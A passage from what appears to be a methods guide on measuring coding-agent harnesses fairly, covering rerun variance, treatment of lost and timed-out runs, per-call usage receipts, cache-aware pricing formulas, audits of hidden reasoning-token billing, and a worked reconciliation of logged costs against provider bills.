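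Ranking the arms on a single task can take many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, pairing each agent with two models and running each pairing 52 times. On their accuracy measure, the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and a reliable ranking of the agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

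Three runs were still useful to someone who only wanted a good program, since the best of three usually beat a single attempt. But 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven that scored highest. An evaluator should decide how to treat such runs before looking at the results.

The same goes for runs lost to infrastructure faults, such as a crashed container or an exhausted account. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, repeated lost runs up to twice, but graded runs that hit the time limit on whatever patch they had produced. Of those 81 timed-out runs, 22 had a passing patch. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, left lost runs out of the pass rate, while Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, counted them as failures. One of Liu and Han's arms passed 19 tasks and lost 2 of its 45 runs, so its pass rate is 44.2% with lost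 runs excluded and would be 42.2% if they counted as failures.

Leaving out lost runs makes a harness look better than it is if it causes its own crashes, for instance by using too much memory, but counting them as failures penalises an arm that lost runs by chance. Under either rule, readers need the number of lost runs in each arm.

### Changing the harness and changing nothing

Liu and Han judged differences between harnesses against the variation between reruns. They ran seven models in Anthropic's Claude Code, in the open-source OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks rated as taking a human more than an hour, and four also attempted 447 others from the same benchmark. The agents had no web access, because in 71% of earlier DeepSeek and Qwen runs with access, the agent had fetched the real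 fix from GitHub.

The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each arm passed on each attempt at the set. The last column is the mean cost per run in the most expensive harness divided by the mean cost per run in the cheapest. The two Qwen models ran on local machines and had no list price.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | – |
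| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | 1.08 |

No harness was consistently best. Averaged over the seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses was 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals for all three pairs included zero. On the larger set, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

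They also counted the tasks whose outcome changed from one attempt at the set to the next. The median share of hard tasks with a different outcome was 13% when the model and harness stayed the same, 13% when the harness changed and 26% when the model changed. No harness seemed to reliably win particular tasks. In 12 cases, two harnesses had different outcomes on the same task both times. The same harness won twice in 5 of them, and the winner switched in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

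This doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good. With 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. The larger set would reveal a 5-point difference four times out of five, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 93% of the tasks in that set in every harness, which leaves little room for one harness to score higher than the others. Liu and Han found no detectable difference on two other benchmarks, for spreadsheets and data analysis, but they tested only one model on those.

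Results for that model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also show how misleading a single comparison can be. On the larger set, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart on the first attempt and 3.4 points apart on the second. The second difference was significant even after correction for testing three pairs of harnesses (p = 0.024). Over both attempts, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some pairings of model and harness did differ substantially. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. OpenCode limits each reply to 32,000 tokens. 34 of its runs ended when a reply hit that limit, and 33 of those runs failed. Claude Code instead prompts the model to continue when a reply is cut off. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the limit causing the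 gap, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A harness that does badly with one model may also do well with another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

The cost difference between harnesses also depended on the model, ranging from 8% with Claude Opus 5.5 to a factor of three or four with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its growing conversation made it use the most tokens. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the pass rate.

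### What a tight cap measures

Liu and Han also calculated how an equal token budget would change these results. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first attempt at the larger set, where the three harnesses had almost identical pass rates. They counted a run as a failure if its output exceeded about 7,900 tokens, the median for the three harnesses combined.

| Harness | Median output (tokens) | Pass rate without the cap | Pass rate with the cap |
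|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6,400 | 82.7% | 53.5% |
| OpenCode | 7,300 | 82.9% | 49.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 9,900 | 82.7% | 33.7% |

A cap at the median fails about half of all runs regardless of patch quality, and it penalizes the harness with the longest output most. The 20-point gap therefore measures how many tokens each harness uses, not how many tasks it can solve.

The cap also ignores input tokens, and mini-SWE-agent sends by far the shortest instructions. The three harnesses cost nearly the same on these tasks, at 0.143 to 0.148 yuan per run. A cap on cost might have left their pass rates much closer together, although that depends on how the costs were spread across runs.

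Liu and Han applied the cap to finished runs and used each run's final token count, not the count at its first correct patch, so the pass rates under a real cap might be higher.

A cap of 7,900 output tokens is useful for someone who has to stop agents at that point and wants to know which harness finishes within the limit. To find out which harness solves more tasks, it is better to set a cap that hardly any run reaches and report token use separately.

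### A fortyfold gap in tokens

Vats and Golev found a far larger difference in token use. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, with one run per task. Their count of tokens per solved task includes tokens used in failed runs.

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
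|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For the same model, pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Eight points is four tasks out of 50, and in Liu and Han's experiment a rerun alone changed the number of passes by up to three out of 45 tasks. Without a rerun, we can't tell whether the harness affected the pass rate.

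OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models. Every run had a 15-minute limit, but Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a 40-turn limit, which OpenCode did not. The turn limit can't explain much of the gap, because OpenCode averaged 22 to 27 turns and Goose averaged 18 to 25.

The token count for Goose looks too low. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks at 28,142 tokens per solved task, or about 13,500 tokens per run. Over 18 turns, that is about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Even mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness in Liu and Han's study, started from a prompt of about 1,400 tokens, so 750 per turn is hard to explain if the count includes all resent input.

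One possible explanation is that the count covers only the last call. Documentation quoting Goose's source code describes two counters: total_tokens for the latest model call and accumulated_total_tokens for the running sum. Vats and Golev used a field that gives only a total, but they don't specify which field. If it was total_tokens, 13,500 tokens would be the size of the final prompt and reply, which is plausible after 18 turns.

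The counts for the other two harnesses may be too high. Vats and Golev added up prompt, completion and cached tokens from ATIF logs. But NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Final Metrics* defines the prompt total as including cached tokens, and the worked example in Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is consistent with that. Adding them again would count them twice, which would nearly double the total if most of the input was cached.

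These two errors could explain most of the gap between Goose and OpenCode, though neither is confirmed. If Goose's prompts and replies grew steadily from 5,000 tokens in the first call to 13,500 in the eighteenth, a run would have used roughly 167,000 tokens, or 347,000 per solved task. OpenCode's consumption per solved task would then be about 3 times as high, not 41 times. If 90% of OpenCode's input was also cached and counted twice, the true ratio would be less than 2. The 5,000-token starting size and the 90% cached share are guesses.

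Vats and Golev mention token accounting as one likely contributor. They argue that the ratio is robust because it uses token totals, even though Goose doesn't report input and output separately. That argument works only if every total covers all the calls in a run and counts each token once.

Large differences can also be real. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as a lighter harness, PI.DEV, at similar success rates. Claude Code sent a fixed prompt 12 to 15 times as long and took 2 to 7 times as many turns, so a gap of that size is believable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same model cost $1.86 per run in Claude Code and $0.08 in another harness, pi. Most of that difference came from how much of the input the provider had cached, which a comparison of total tokens would not show. Missing usage records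 for some runs can make it impossible to tell which arm was cheaper, as with one of the models in Arjmandi's comparison.

Readers can check a published token count by dividing the average tokens per run by the average number of model calls. If the result is smaller than the first prompt, and the harness doesn't shorten its prompts during the run, the count probably leaves out input that was sent again in later calls.

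## Recording the usage of every call and putting a price on it

To rule out errors like those suspected in the Goose and OpenCode counts, readers need to know which calls a total covers and what each call used. The harness therefore has to save a record of usage, or usage receipt, for every model and tool call. The provider supplies part of the receipt, such as AWS's *TokenUsage*, which lists separate counts of input, output, cache reads and cache writes for one model call. The harness has to add the rest, such as which run the call belonged to.

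### The fields of a usage receipt

| Field | Content | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and attempt identifier | The arm, task, run and call, with a new number for each retry | Which run spent the money, and are two similar records a retry or a duplicate? |
| Exact model version | The version named in the provider's reply, and the service that supplied it | Which model did the work, and which prices apply? |
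| Uncached input | Input tokens billed at the full price | How much new text did the model have to process? |
| Cache reads | Input tokens reused from earlier calls | How large was the caching discount? |
| Cache writes | Input tokens newly stored, and for how long | Did caching save more than it cost? |
| Output | All tokens the model generated | What did the replies cost? |
| Reasoning tokens | The part of the output that went on reasoning | How much of the billed output could nobody read? |
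| Tool charges | Fees for searches and other paid tools | Was an arm that relies on tools really cheaper? |
| Time | Start and end of the call | How long did the run take, and where did it wait? |
| End reason | Finished, cut off, refused, timed out or cancelled | Did the model stop by itself? |
| Price table version | The date, region and service tier of the prices | Did the agent's usage change, or only the prices? |

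*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) proposes a billing protocol, TokenProv, whose receipts contain most of these fields. Each retry gets a new call identifier but keeps the identifier of its retry group, so an auditor can see that two calls belong to the same step and that the provider may have charged for both. TokenProv also requires receipts for calls that fail after the provider has accepted them.

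Pricing a call requires the exact model version, not just a name such as "Claude Opus". According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Claude Opus 5 in every category. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have the same input and output prices, but reading a million tokens from the cache costs $1 with Fable 5 and $0.25 with Fable 5.1. Token counts also depend on the version, because Claude models from 4.7 onwards divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones.

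Evaluators also need to record each call separately, because the price per token can depend on the length of the prompt, which a run's total token count doesn't show. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. Without caching, 600,000 input tokens cost $0.06 in ten calls of 60,000 tokens each, but $0.30 in four calls of 150,000.

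The time field can explain sudden jumps in cost. Anthropic's cheaper kind of cache storage lasts five minutes, and each read renews it. If an agent has 90,000 tokens in the cache and then waits six minutes for a test suite, the next call has to store them all again. At Claude Opus 5's prices, that costs $0.56, instead of the $0.045 it would cost to read them from the cache.

Prices can also change, or fail to change when expected. Anthropic announced that Claude Sonnet 5's prices would rise on 1 September 2026, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens, but it cancelled the increase. An evaluator who still used the announced prices would overstate input and output costs by 50%.

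### The price of one call

If the provider's input count includes cached tokens, the cost of a call is

cost = (input − reads − writes) × input price + reads × read price + writes × write price + output × output price + tool charges

The example below uses the Claude Opus 5 prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), dated 31 August. The call had 100,000 input tokens, of which the provider read 80,000 from the cache and wrote 10,000 to it. The model generated 2,000 output tokens and used no paid tools.

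| Category | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 10,000 | $5.00 | $0.0500 |
| Cache reads | 80,000 | $0.50 | $0.0400 |
| Cache writes | 10,000 | $6.25 | $0.0625 |
| Output | 2,000 | $25.00 | $0.0500 |
| Total | 102,000 | | $0.2025 |

An evaluator who charged all the input at the full rate would get $0.50 for input and $0.05 for output, or $0.55 in total. That is 2.7 times the correct figure of about $0.20.

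Ignoring caching can reverse a comparison. If a second arm sends only 60,000 input tokens but never uses the cache, its call costs $0.35 with the same number of output tokens. That is more than the first arm's call costs, but the evaluator would conclude that it was cheaper.

The same tokens can also have several correct prices. If the cache lasts an hour instead of five minutes, cache writes cost $10 per million tokens and the call costs $0.24. Anthropic's batch service, which halves every price, would reduce the cost of the original call to about $0.10. Restricting the original call to servers in the United States would add 10%. The price table version therefore has to identify the service tier and region as well as the date.

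Some providers leave cached tokens out of the input count, so the evaluator should not subtract them. According to Strands Agents' *Usage*, part of the documentation for an agent toolkit, the input count for a single call already includes cached tokens if input plus output equals the reported total. The formula has no term for reasoning tokens because providers usually include them in the output count.

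An evaluator who reaches a model through a gateway (a third-party service that forwards requests) also needs to check the gateway's prices. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) reports one such check.

This audit compared what ten commercial gateways charged for GPT-4o with the charges expected from their published prices and reported token counts. Eight charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6% too much and one 62.8% too much. Published prices varied even more. A set of prompts that cost $2.27 directly from the developer cost $10.14 at one gateway that billed correctly, although the output was only 13% longer. Gateways may also substitute another model. At one of them, only 13% of the responses sold as GPT-5 resembled GPT-5's, compared with 97% from the developer's own service.

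### What belongs in the cost of a run

An arm's cost should include everything a user would pay to get the same work from the same setup. Money the evaluator spends only on measuring the agent or developing the setup belongs on a separate line.

| Item | Why it goes missing | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and retried calls | The harness saves usage only when a reply arrives | Include them, and mark unknown usage as unknown, never as zero |
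| Cancelled runs | The evaluator deletes them along with their scores | Include them, and state the amount separately |
| Subagents | Each one keeps its own log | Include them at the prices of their own models |
| Summarising calls | The harness makes them outside the agent's turns | Include them |
| Graders | They run after the agent has finished | Report them separately, unless they help the agent or choose its answer |
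| Search tools | Another company may send the bill | Include them as tool charges |
| Sandbox machines | The bill is by the hour, or the evaluator owns them | Include rent, and report the type and hours of owned machines |
| Tuning before the scored runs | It happens before record-keeping starts | Report the total separately |

Failed calls are hard to price because the provider may never return a usage report. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) recorded the response identifiers, returned model versions, token usage and errors for 4,800 requests. The recorded tokens implied a cost of $1.113, but Gupta warns that this is not an invoice, since 17 requests failed in transit and may have been billed. At the average cost per request, those 17 would add less than half a cent. In a long agent run, however, a single failed call can contain 100,000 tokens or more. If the harness reserves money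 before each call, the reserved amount is an upper bound on the cost of a failed call.

A usage record that leaves out subagents can miss most of the work. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes software for checking proofs in which the main agent only coordinates, while subagents do all the proving and reviewing. The software's accounting script reads the transcripts of every session and subagent and adds up their tokens by role, model and result. The script's cost estimates at list prices agree with the cost reported by Claude Code, the harness the software uses, as long as the price table is current.

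Calls that summarise the conversation are few but large. At $5 per million tokens, summarising 130,000 tokens costs $0.65 in input alone if none of them are cached. Search fees can also add to the bill. In 2025, one research service charged $9 per 1,000 web pages, so an agent that analysed 200 pages would have spent $1.80. Machine time can be a smaller expense. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour a managed agent session runs, in addition to tokens. At that rate, machine time would have added about $36 to the $2,600 cost of the 19-day MirrorCode run.

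A grader's cost belongs to the arm if the pass rate depends on the grader, as it does when the grader tells the agent whether each submission is correct or picks the best of ten answers. The cost of a grader that only marks the finished answer is left out, because a user wouldn't need that grader.

In an arm with 100 runs, suppose the main agent's calls cost $100, subagents $40, summaries $9, retries $6, searches $5 and rented machines $4. The mean cost per run is $1.64, but an evaluator who read only the main agent's log would report $1. If the evaluator also spent $300 trying out prompts beforehand, including that would add $3 per run, but only 3 cents per run if there were 10,000 runs, even though the agent is the same. Reporting the $300 separately lets readers divide it by the number of tasks they expect to run.

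### Reasoning tokens that users cannot count

OpenAI and several other providers bill for reasoning tokens that users can't read in full. An example call in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) included 2,624 such tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that four OpenAI models of the time generated 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token, so at least 96% of the output was invisible to users. Providers have legitimate reasons to hide the reasoning, which is often long and messy and could help competitors copy the model, but users then have to trust the provider's token count.

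Researchers have tried to check these counts from outside. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check both the number of hidden tokens and their relevance to the answer. In its experiments, this detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens* instead estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer, which is difficult. When Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict how many reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 had used, only 20% to 29% of the predictions came within 25% of the true number.

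*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both of these methods and a third, statistical one against a simulated dishonest provider. All three failed to detect large overcharges. With CoIn, the provider could inflate the count of hidden tokens by an average of 1,469%, which would turn an honest $100 bill into $1,569. Even when the auditor could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the total by 51%, partly because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

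All three methods rely on evidence that the provider supplies or controls. Stronger verification would need evidence that the provider can't alter, which could come from protected hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that repeats the call. Hoque and colleagues caution that hardware that only counts tokens would not be enough, because a provider could feed it reasoning that the model never produced. Their experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, but don't show that any provider does it.

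TokenProv is designed to close this gap by linking the reported usage to the call's actual execution, through either protected hardware or a cryptographic proof. In tests by Du and colleagues, it rejected all 1,600 fraud attempts. A simpler version with signed receipts kept throughput at 94% to 107% of normal, so this kind of record-keeping need not slow a service much. However, it requires providers to take part, and an evaluator can't force them to.

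An accurate count can still include tokens that the task didn't need. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for services that secretly make a model write longer answers. They asked each question twice, the second time with an addition that encourages a longer answer. If a service already lengthens its answers, the addition should have little effect. Seven of 15 third-party services showed this pattern, which the researchers say is not proof of misconduct. All seven advertised models from the GPT-5 series, and none of the four services offering GPT-4o mini showed the pattern. The researchers had calibrated their test on other models, so the pattern may only mean that GPT-5 models respond less to the addition.

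An evaluator's dollar cost is what the provider charged, even if the token count behind the charge is wrong. The reasoning token count is weaker evidence of how much work the model did, and evaluators should label it as reported by the provider. Evaluators who run an open model on their own machines can count every token themselves.

### Twelve benchmark papers and their missing costs

The papers that introduced several well-known agent benchmarks don't report even basic cost figures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined eight papers on agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and four on older benchmarks without agents, such as HumanEval. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for what it disclosed about the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure.

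A paper could earn full marks for cost by reporting token counts, running time or a dollar amount at a stated rate. All eight agent papers scored zero, and none disclosed the cost of running the models in any form. The four older papers averaged 0.5 for cost, but the only one with full marks reported the computing used for training. Across all five categories, the agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66.

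The audit is small, and one person scored everything in a single pass. For two of the agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor used only the abstract and the project's README, so the full papers may contain cost figures that the audit missed. The AgentBench paper gives an approximate number of model calls, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered awarding it half a mark for that. They scored only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later evaluations on the same benchmarks may disclose more, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does.

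Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they recommend that harnesses produce the missing information automatically. Their template for such a record has fields for input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, running time, dollar cost and the source of the prices, but none for cache reads or writes. For the call priced above, it would list 100,000 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens and a cost of $0.20, but a reader calculating the cost from those token counts would get $0.55.

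## Checking the records against the bill

Even detailed usage receipts can add up to the wrong total, because the software may misread a field or lose some calls' records. The provider's bill is a separate record of the same spending, so evaluators can use it to find both kinds of error. An August 2026 version of Arjmandi's harness comparison contained both, and the 8 September revision withdrew its main cost findings.

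### Similar pass rates, disputed costs

Arjmandi ran two models on the same 80 tasks, each model in two harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK. Both also ran in deepagents, a harness that supports models from many providers. Sixty-one tasks came from private codebases and 19 from recent programming contests. Each pairing of model and harness ran every task twice, with a limit of 20 minutes per run.

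With Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 48.8% in the Claude Agent SDK and 50.0% in deepagents. With GPT-5.5, it was 55.6% in the Codex SDK and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for both differences include zero, but they also include gaps of several points either way. The Opus average may combine opposite effects, since the Claude Agent SDK scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on the codebase tasks and 23.7 points higher on the contest tasks. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and wants a new experiment to test it.

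The treatment of timeouts mattered more than the choice of harness. The August version described runs that hit the time limit as failures, but 22 of these 81 runs had passed. The total includes two further arms with other models. Opus hit the limit 32 times in deepagents, passing 11 of those runs, and once in the Claude Agent SDK. Counting the 11 as failures would have lowered its pass rate in deepagents from 50% to 43%.

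With pass rates this close, a buyer might choose by cost. The August version put deepagents' cost per success at 2.6 times the Claude Agent SDK's and 1.8 times the Codex SDK's. The revised estimates are 1.3 to 1.6 times and 1.2 times, respectively.

### How 1,000 input tokens became 1,950

Some software reports an inclusive input count, which contains cached tokens, and some reports an exclusive count, which leaves them out. Anthropic's API uses exclusive counts, so Anthropic's *Prompt caching* tells developers to add cache reads and cache writes to the input count to get the total. An exclusive count can be a tiny fraction of the total. One record in *Discrepancies between cursor-CLI `usage` and billing*, a forum thread about the coding tool Cursor, showed 7 input tokens, 147,695 cache reads and 39,331 cache writes, for a total of 187,033 tokens.

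For every harness, Arjmandi's software added cached tokens to the input count if the record used Anthropic's field names for them. Suppose a run has 1,000 input tokens, including 900 cache reads and 50 cache writes.

1. The Claude Agent SDK reports 50 input tokens and lists the 950 cached ones separately. The rule adds them and correctly logs 1,000.
2. The Codex SDK reports an inclusive count and uses a different field name for cached tokens. The rule adds nothing, which is also correct.
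3. In deepagents, the input count is already 1,000. But the evaluation software had copied the cached amounts into fields with Anthropic's names, so the rule adds 950 again and logs 1,950.

The share of cache reads then appears to be 900 out of 1,950, or 46%, when it is really 90%. The August version reported a share of about 48% in the deepagents arms and attributed it to how the agent worked. The true share was between 87% and 98% in every arm.

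Another fault made the price calculation charge for cache writes twice. It subtracted only cache reads from the input before charging the full price. The table shows the combined effect on a run with 1 million input tokens in the same proportions, at $5 per million for uncached input, $0.50 for cache reads and $6.25 for cache writes.

| | Correct | Logged for the Claude Agent SDK | Logged for deepagents |
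|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens charged at the full price | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Charge at the full price | $0.25 | $0.50 | $5.25 |
| Cache reads | $0.45 | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Cache writes | $0.31 | $0.31 | $0.31 |
| Total | $1.01 | $1.26 | $6.01 |

Identical usage would therefore look almost five times as expensive in deepagents. Arjmandi repriced the raw usage records to correct the actual cost figures.

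| Arm | Passing runs | Logged cost | Corrected cost | Corrected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Claude Agent SDK | 78 | $275 | $242 | $3.10 |
| Opus 4.8, deepagents | 80 | $3,129 | $406 | $5.07 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex SDK | 87 | $251 | $251 | $2.88 |
| GPT-5.5, deepagents | 86 | $1,938 | $292 | $3.39 |

In the original log, a success with Opus cost 11 times as much in deepagents as in the Claude Agent SDK. After the correction, it cost 1.6 times as much, mainly because deepagents read more tokens from the cache.

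The error also disrupted the experiment. A spending limit halted the main run when the log showed about $3,200 for the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, although the providers had charged only $870. When the run halted, pass rates in the four main arms were about 5 points higher than at the end, perhaps because the slow runs had not yet finished.

Comparing the sum of input and output tokens with the reported total would have exposed the double count. Strands Agents recommends that new software use inclusive counts, in line with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data.

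### Spending without receipts

The corrected costs cover only runs that left a usage record. Arjmandi had also noted the account balances, which show what the providers charged. The table counts every attempt in the main experiment, including retries.

| Account | Charged | Estimated from records | Unexplained | Attempts without a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $553.62 | $542.72 | 2% | 6 of 320 |
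| Anthropic | $989.44 | $701.02 | 29% | 58 of 357 |

For the period before the halt, the estimate for OpenAI was 4% below the bill. Arjmandi puts the unexplained share on the Anthropic account at 25–29%. The close match for OpenAI suggests the corrected method works when nearly all the records exist. But this comparison only checks the account total, so errors in the two arms could cancel out.

On the Anthropic account, 33 of the missing records belonged to the Claude Agent SDK and 25 to deepagents. This fairly even split doesn't show how much each arm spent, but it limits how much the unrecorded spending could change the comparison.

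Let A and B be the observed costs of two arms, a and b their numbers of passing runs, and R the unallocated spending. If x dollars of R belong to arm A, the rest belongs to arm B, and the ratio of their costs per success is

ratio = ((B + R − x)/b) / ((A + x)/a)

As x rises from 0 to R, the numerator falls and the denominator rises, so the ratio falls throughout. Its lowest value is at x = R and its highest at x = 0:

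(B/b) / ((A + R)/a) ≤ ratio ≤ ((B + R)/b) / (A/a)

Arm A is Opus in the Claude Agent SDK, with A = $295.28 and a = 78. Arm B is Opus in deepagents, with B = $405.73 and b = 80. R is $288.42.

- Without the missing money, the costs per success are $3.79 and $5.07, a ratio of 1.34.
- If all of it belongs to the Claude Agent SDK, they are $7.48 and $5.07, a ratio of 0.68.
- If all of it belongs to deepagents, they are $3.79 and $8.68, a ratio of 2.29.

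We can't tell which of the two arms was cheaper, because the ratio could be below 1, which would mean deepagents was. That would be the case if the Claude Agent SDK accounts for more than $193 (67%) of the missing money. The SDK accounts for 57% of the missing records, so this reversal is quite possible.

A confidence interval based on the recorded costs would not have revealed this, because it covers only the chance variation between tasks. Resampling the tasks gives an interval of 1.06 to 1.71 for the ratio of 1.34, which makes deepagents look reliably more expensive. For GPT-5.5, only $10.90 was unallocated, and the same formula gives bounds of 1.13 and 1.22, so missing spending could not have reversed that order.

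The bounds also depend on the observed costs being right. The $295.28 for the Claude Agent SDK is the SDK's own estimate, while the raw token counts give $242. Using the lower figure raises the unallocated spending to about $342 and the upper bound to 3.0. The lower bound stays at 0.68 because A + R is the bill minus B.

Cache prices alone can't explain the difference between $242 and $295. They would have to be about $14 per million tokens written to the cache, and Anthropic charges at most $10 for this model class. Another possible explanation is subagent usage, which, according to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, the SDK includes in its dollar figure but not in its main usage field. The guide also says that the dollar figure is an estimate from a built-in price list and may differ from the bill.

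A spending limit on each run can narrow the bounds. Each run in the Claude Agent SDK had an $8 limit, so the 33 runs without records should have cost at most $264, less than the missing $288. If the limit held, the lower bound rises from 0.68 to 0.75, which is still below 1.

### Why missing runs are often expensive ones

Usage records tend to go missing when a run fails or is interrupted. According to Anthropic, a connection or process failure produces no final result message, and after a crash the final message may show zero for every cost. OpenAI's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, says that an interrupted reply may never deliver its usage totals. GitHub's *usage and billing* says that usage reports are sent live and not repeated when a session resumes, so a program that isn't receiving them at the time misses them.

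Long runs have more opportunities to fail in these ways, and only long runs reach the time limit. In the deepagents arm with Opus, 32 runs hit the time limit and 25 attempts had no usage record. The corresponding counts were 7 and 6 with GPT-5.5, and 12 and 9 with Gemini. The missing records may not all belong to runs that timed out, but the arms with more timeouts also had more missing records. The Claude Agent SDK lost 33 records with only one timeout, so crashes and other errors must explain most of those.

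If the 58 attempts without records account for all of the missing $288, they cost an average of $4.97 each, compared with $2.34 for attempts with records, so leaving them out lowers the average. Leaving out a run that fails because the account has no credit raises the average instead, since such a run costs almost nothing.

The following invented example has two arms with 100 runs each. Every run that times out loses its receipt.

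| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs | 80 at $2.00 | 98 at $2.40 |
| Timed-out runs | 20 at $6.00 | 2 at $6.00 |
| Mean cost of runs with receipts | $2.00 | $2.40 |
| True mean cost | $2.80 | $2.47 |

An evaluator who drops the runs without receipts finds arm 1 cheaper, although it is more expensive. Counting those runs as $0 increases the error by lowering arm 1's mean to $1.60. The error can be even larger for cost per success, because a timed-out run may pass and, without a receipt, add a success at no recorded cost.

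### What to do about the gaps

Excluding interrupted runs from a cost figure can be reasonable if the aim is to measure what an undisturbed run costs. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) includes only the run that produced each final result in its main cost figure, and keeps earlier interrupted runs as separate records of stability. But if the agent or its harness caused the interruptions, a user would have to pay for the interrupted runs too.

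A single missing usage record may have little effect on the reported cost. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) counts one attempt without a usage record as zero. Its totals imply about 210 attempts per agent, so if the missing attempt cost an average amount, that agent's mean is only about half a percent too low. Readers can make this estimate because the paper discloses the missing record.

Imputation, or replacing a missing value with an estimate, works best when most of the record survives. *NatureBench* (2026) estimates missing output counts from the length of the agent's saved text, at four characters per token, which can miss reasoning that never appears in the text. For crashed runs in the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic recommends adding up the usage reported on each message, counting each message identifier once. This recovers the main agent's input and cached tokens, but not its output or its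 subagents' usage. In Arjmandi's Claude Agent SDK arm, input and cached tokens made up about 75% of the recorded cost, so even a partial recovery would have helped.

If no record of a run survives, assigning it the average cost of the recorded runs gives the same mean as dropping it. In the Opus comparison, this would add about $133, less than half of the missing $288. The table compares this with other ways of treating the gap.

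| Treatment of the missing spending | Cost ratio, deepagents to Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.34 |
| Give each missing run its arm's average recorded cost | 1.29 |
| Divide the $288 by the number of missing runs in each arm | 1.12 |
| Allocate all of it to the Claude Agent SDK | 0.68 |
| Allocate all of it to deepagents | 2.29 |

Bounds are safer because they don't require a guess about the missing runs. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) labels the costs of attempts with missing usage records as lower bounds. The label is accurate, but two lower bounds can't show which of two arms was cheaper. That also requires an upper bound, which can come from the bill, a budget or the amounts reserved before each call.

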